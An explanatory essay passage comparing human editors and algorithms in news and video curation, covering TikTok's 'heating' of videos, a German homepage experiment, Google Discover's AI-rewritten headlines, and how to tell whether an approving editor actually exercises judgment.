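TikTok had the opposite arrangement, in which staff chose some of the videos in a feed that users took to be automated. Forbes revealed this in *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), drawing on internal documents and six current and former employees. Staff could "heat" a video by pushing it into people's For You feeds until it reached a chosen number of views.

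According to a document from the Forbes investigation, quoted by Deseret News, heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of all daily views. But TikTok's spokesperson told Forbes that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds and that only a few people in the United States could approve it for American users (Tubefilter, 2023).

Both figures could be right, because one is a share of views and the other seems to be a share of videos. If they describe the same country and period, the average heated video got between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video. A viewer with a typical feed who watched 200 videos a day would have seen two to four heated ones, although TikTok's figure makes heating sound negligible.

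Gizmodo reports that TikTok's internal policy listed several acceptable reasons for heating a video. Two of them, to "promote diverse content" and to "push important information", are the sort of reasons an editor might give. A third, to "attract influencers", sounds more like a commercial reason. Some employees heated their own accounts or their spouses'.

Heating is a clear case of human selection, because staff picked particular videos, which spread as a result. This is much closer to an editor's work than what Trending's reviewers did after August 2016. It also differs from the boost for Elon Musk's tweets, which applied to everything he posted. Editors can abuse their control too, for example by putting a husband's novel on the front page, and the usual protection is that readers know whom to blame. TikTok's viewers could not tell which videos staff had chosen, let alone who had chosen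 them or why. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step".

### One homepage slot, chosen by an editor or an algorithm

News publishers start with editors and have to decide how much to hand over to software. Microsoft moved its news pages entirely away from human editing, according to *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation* (2023). Many older news organisations have been more cautious. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) tested a mix of editorial and automated selection on a major Norwegian news site. Even modest personalisation led readers to click more and navigate with less effort.

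*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a much larger experiment that compared the two directly on a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, each visit to the homepage was randomly assigned either the editor's order or a version in which software filled the fourth position. The software used the reader's past clicks and what was popular with other readers to predict which kind of article they were most likely to click on. It then picked an article of that kind from the roughly 80 that the editor had put on the page, typically moving it up ten places.

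| Comparison | Clicks on the fourth position, software against editor |
|---|---|
| All visits | −1.1% |
| The same readers' visits with and without the software | About +4% |
| Readers with about 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days when the software got no new personal data | −11% |

The first two results conflict because the software did badly with people it had no data on. These people, who visited only once, made up about a fifth of the sample. Comparing each reader's visits with that reader's other visits leaves them out. The editor did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits, and the software did better after about five.

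The six bad days happened because somebody had written the year 2017 into the code by mistake, so at the start of January 2018 the software stopped receiving new information about what each person had read. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, such as unexpected turns in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Past clicks are a poor guide to such stories. Kizielewicz (2023) reports in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* that more experienced editors did better against the software than less experienced ones.

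Along with the software's gains, readers' clicks became more concentrated on a few subjects. A standard measure of this concentration rose by 6% for the fourth position, and the narrowing grew as readers returned more often.

Claussen and colleagues estimate that automating the whole homepage would earn the site about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with $7,200 for a data scientist. This assumes that every position would gain as much as the fourth, which gets only about 3% of clicks. At the same prices, a gain in the fourth position alone would be worth about $550 a month. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editor and software could raise clicks by up to 13%, so sharing the work has a stronger commercial case than replacing the editor.

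The software could choose only articles that the editor had already selected, so the experiment didn't really set an algorithm against an editor. The editor would have had to defend an article if a reader had complained that it was unfit to publish. But the software put it fourth on that reader's page because their past clicks, and what was popular with everyone else, suggested they were likely to click on that kind of article. The editor could presumably have overruled the software by taking the article off the page, but had no say in which of the remaining articles a particular reader saw in that position.

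Clicks are also a limited measure of an editor's work. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, instead compared what editors and software chose for Apple News over two months. The editors' Top Stories drew more evenly on a more diverse set of sources and included more about policy and international events, while the automated Trending Stories included more about celebrities and entertainment. Some of that difference probably comes from the sections' purposes, because a trending list should contain what is popular.

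Publishers can also build editors' aims into the software. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) measured how the recommender at FD Mediagroep, a Dutch publisher, affected qualities that editors care about, such as the diversity of what people read. They then altered it to encourage more varied reading habits over time. Their two studies involved more than 1,200 users. People define good coverage in a system like this without having to decide where each article goes.

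### Headlines that the newsroom didn't write

Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles, videos and posts that Google shows to people who haven't searched for anything. *Explaining Google Discover* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it supplies about two-thirds of the clicks publishers get from Google. In late 2025 Google began testing AI-written headlines in place of the publishers' own.

Some of the new headlines were wrong. Ars Technica, a technology site, had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to cost as little as a games console, and Google's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed". Another outlet had reported that one AMD graphics card was outselling a range of Nvidia cards at a single German retailer. Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". The Decoder, which gives both examples, notes that Google's rules for Discover forbid clickbait.

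Google described the headlines as a small test to help people grasp stories quickly. By January 2026 it had decided to keep them for what it calls "trending topics". Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) found that many still misrepresented the stories beneath them. The headlines also look so much like ordinary ones that readers may blame the publisher. Shelby Blackley, who manages search strategy for The Athletic's newsroom, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) that "it feels almost like all control is being taken away".

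A headline is one of the most important editorial decisions about a story, and here Google's software replaced the one a newsroom's editor had chosen. Asking who is responsible for the headline can therefore identify the wrong person. Readers can write to the publisher's editor, but that editor didn't choose the new words and may not know that they changed.

Google does apply content standards to the feed as a whole. Google (2026) announced an update in February meant to reduce sensational stories and clickbait and to favour original reporting from sites with expertise. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* that company slides also describe an eligibility check, which filters out low-quality material and stories that break Google's policies. A story that fails this check should stay out however many people would click on it. But checking the publisher's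 article does little good if Google then adds its own misleading headline.

Google may soon supply whole items for Discover, not only headlines. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's job advertisements in October 2026 described teams that would generate AI content for Discover and recommend it to users. When only the headline is rewritten, a newsroom's editor has at least judged the article beneath it. If software writes the item as well, nobody will have judged any part of it unless Google employs people to do so.

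### How the cases compare

| Case | Does anyone judge the item? | Do standards override engagement? | Would an editor's disagreement matter? | Can anyone state the reason? | Does a named person answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trending with its editors | Yes, as news or not | Yes | Yes | Yes, from written rules | No, the contractors were anonymous |
| Trending after August 2016 | Barely | Only to exclude non-events | Rarely | Yes, enough articles existed | An executive, afterwards |
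| A heated TikTok video | Yes | Staff choices do, for good or bad reasons | Yes | Inside the company | No |
| Fourth position on the German homepage | For inclusion, not position | For inclusion only | Only by removing the article | Yes, predicted clicks | The site's editor, for the article |
| An AI headline in Discover | Apparently not | Not reliably | Not the publisher's | Only in general terms | No, and the publisher may get the blame |

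In every case except the heated video, the answer for whether a story may appear differs from the answer for how prominent or how well described it is. An operator can truthfully say that editors control whether a story appears while software controls the rest. Asking the questions about a single placement rather than a whole product makes this division harder to hide.

### An editor who approves everything

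Suppose a site requires an editor's approval before any story goes to the top of its homepage, and the editor has approved the system's first choice 500 times in a row. She may have read every story and agreed, pressed the button without looking, or disliked some of the stories but approved them because she was instructed to. The site's records would look the same in all three cases.

An editor who approves 500 of the system's first choices in a row has a suspicious record only if some of those stories were unfit to publish. If 2% of the system's first choices are unfit, the chance that 500 in a row would all be fit is about 0.004%, so she almost certainly let some through. If only one in 10,000 is unfit, a careful editor would have nothing to reject about 95% of the time. An outsider therefore needs to know what she approved as well as how often.

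The Washington Post's audit supplied that information for Facebook's reviewers, the nearest real example. They let through at least eight false or badly inaccurate stories in under four weeks. Their instructions told them to accept a topic with enough articles and did not ask them to check whether those articles were true, so the mistakes do not necessarily mean they were lazy. They still rejected topics like "#lunch", so counting rejections would have made them look more like editors than they were.

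A publisher could test an editor by adding 20 unsuitable stories to her queue, with a safeguard to stop them from going live. If she rejects 18 of them, her long run of approvals probably reflects agreement. If she approves all 20, the software is choosing the top story and she is only adding a delay. Recording how long she spends on each story would also help, since nobody can check a news report in five seconds.

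An editor who could reject the stories that software selects but doesn't read them is still responsible for the homepage, much as she would be if she printed a news agency's report unread. She has chosen to trust the software and could stop. But she isn't exercising editorial control over the stories, because she isn't judging their content. Her power to intervene might still satisfy some legal tests, whether or not she uses it.

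If her employer won't let her reject anything, putting her name on the page makes accountability worse. Readers would complain to someone who could not have changed the result, while the manager who told her to approve everything would remain anonymous.
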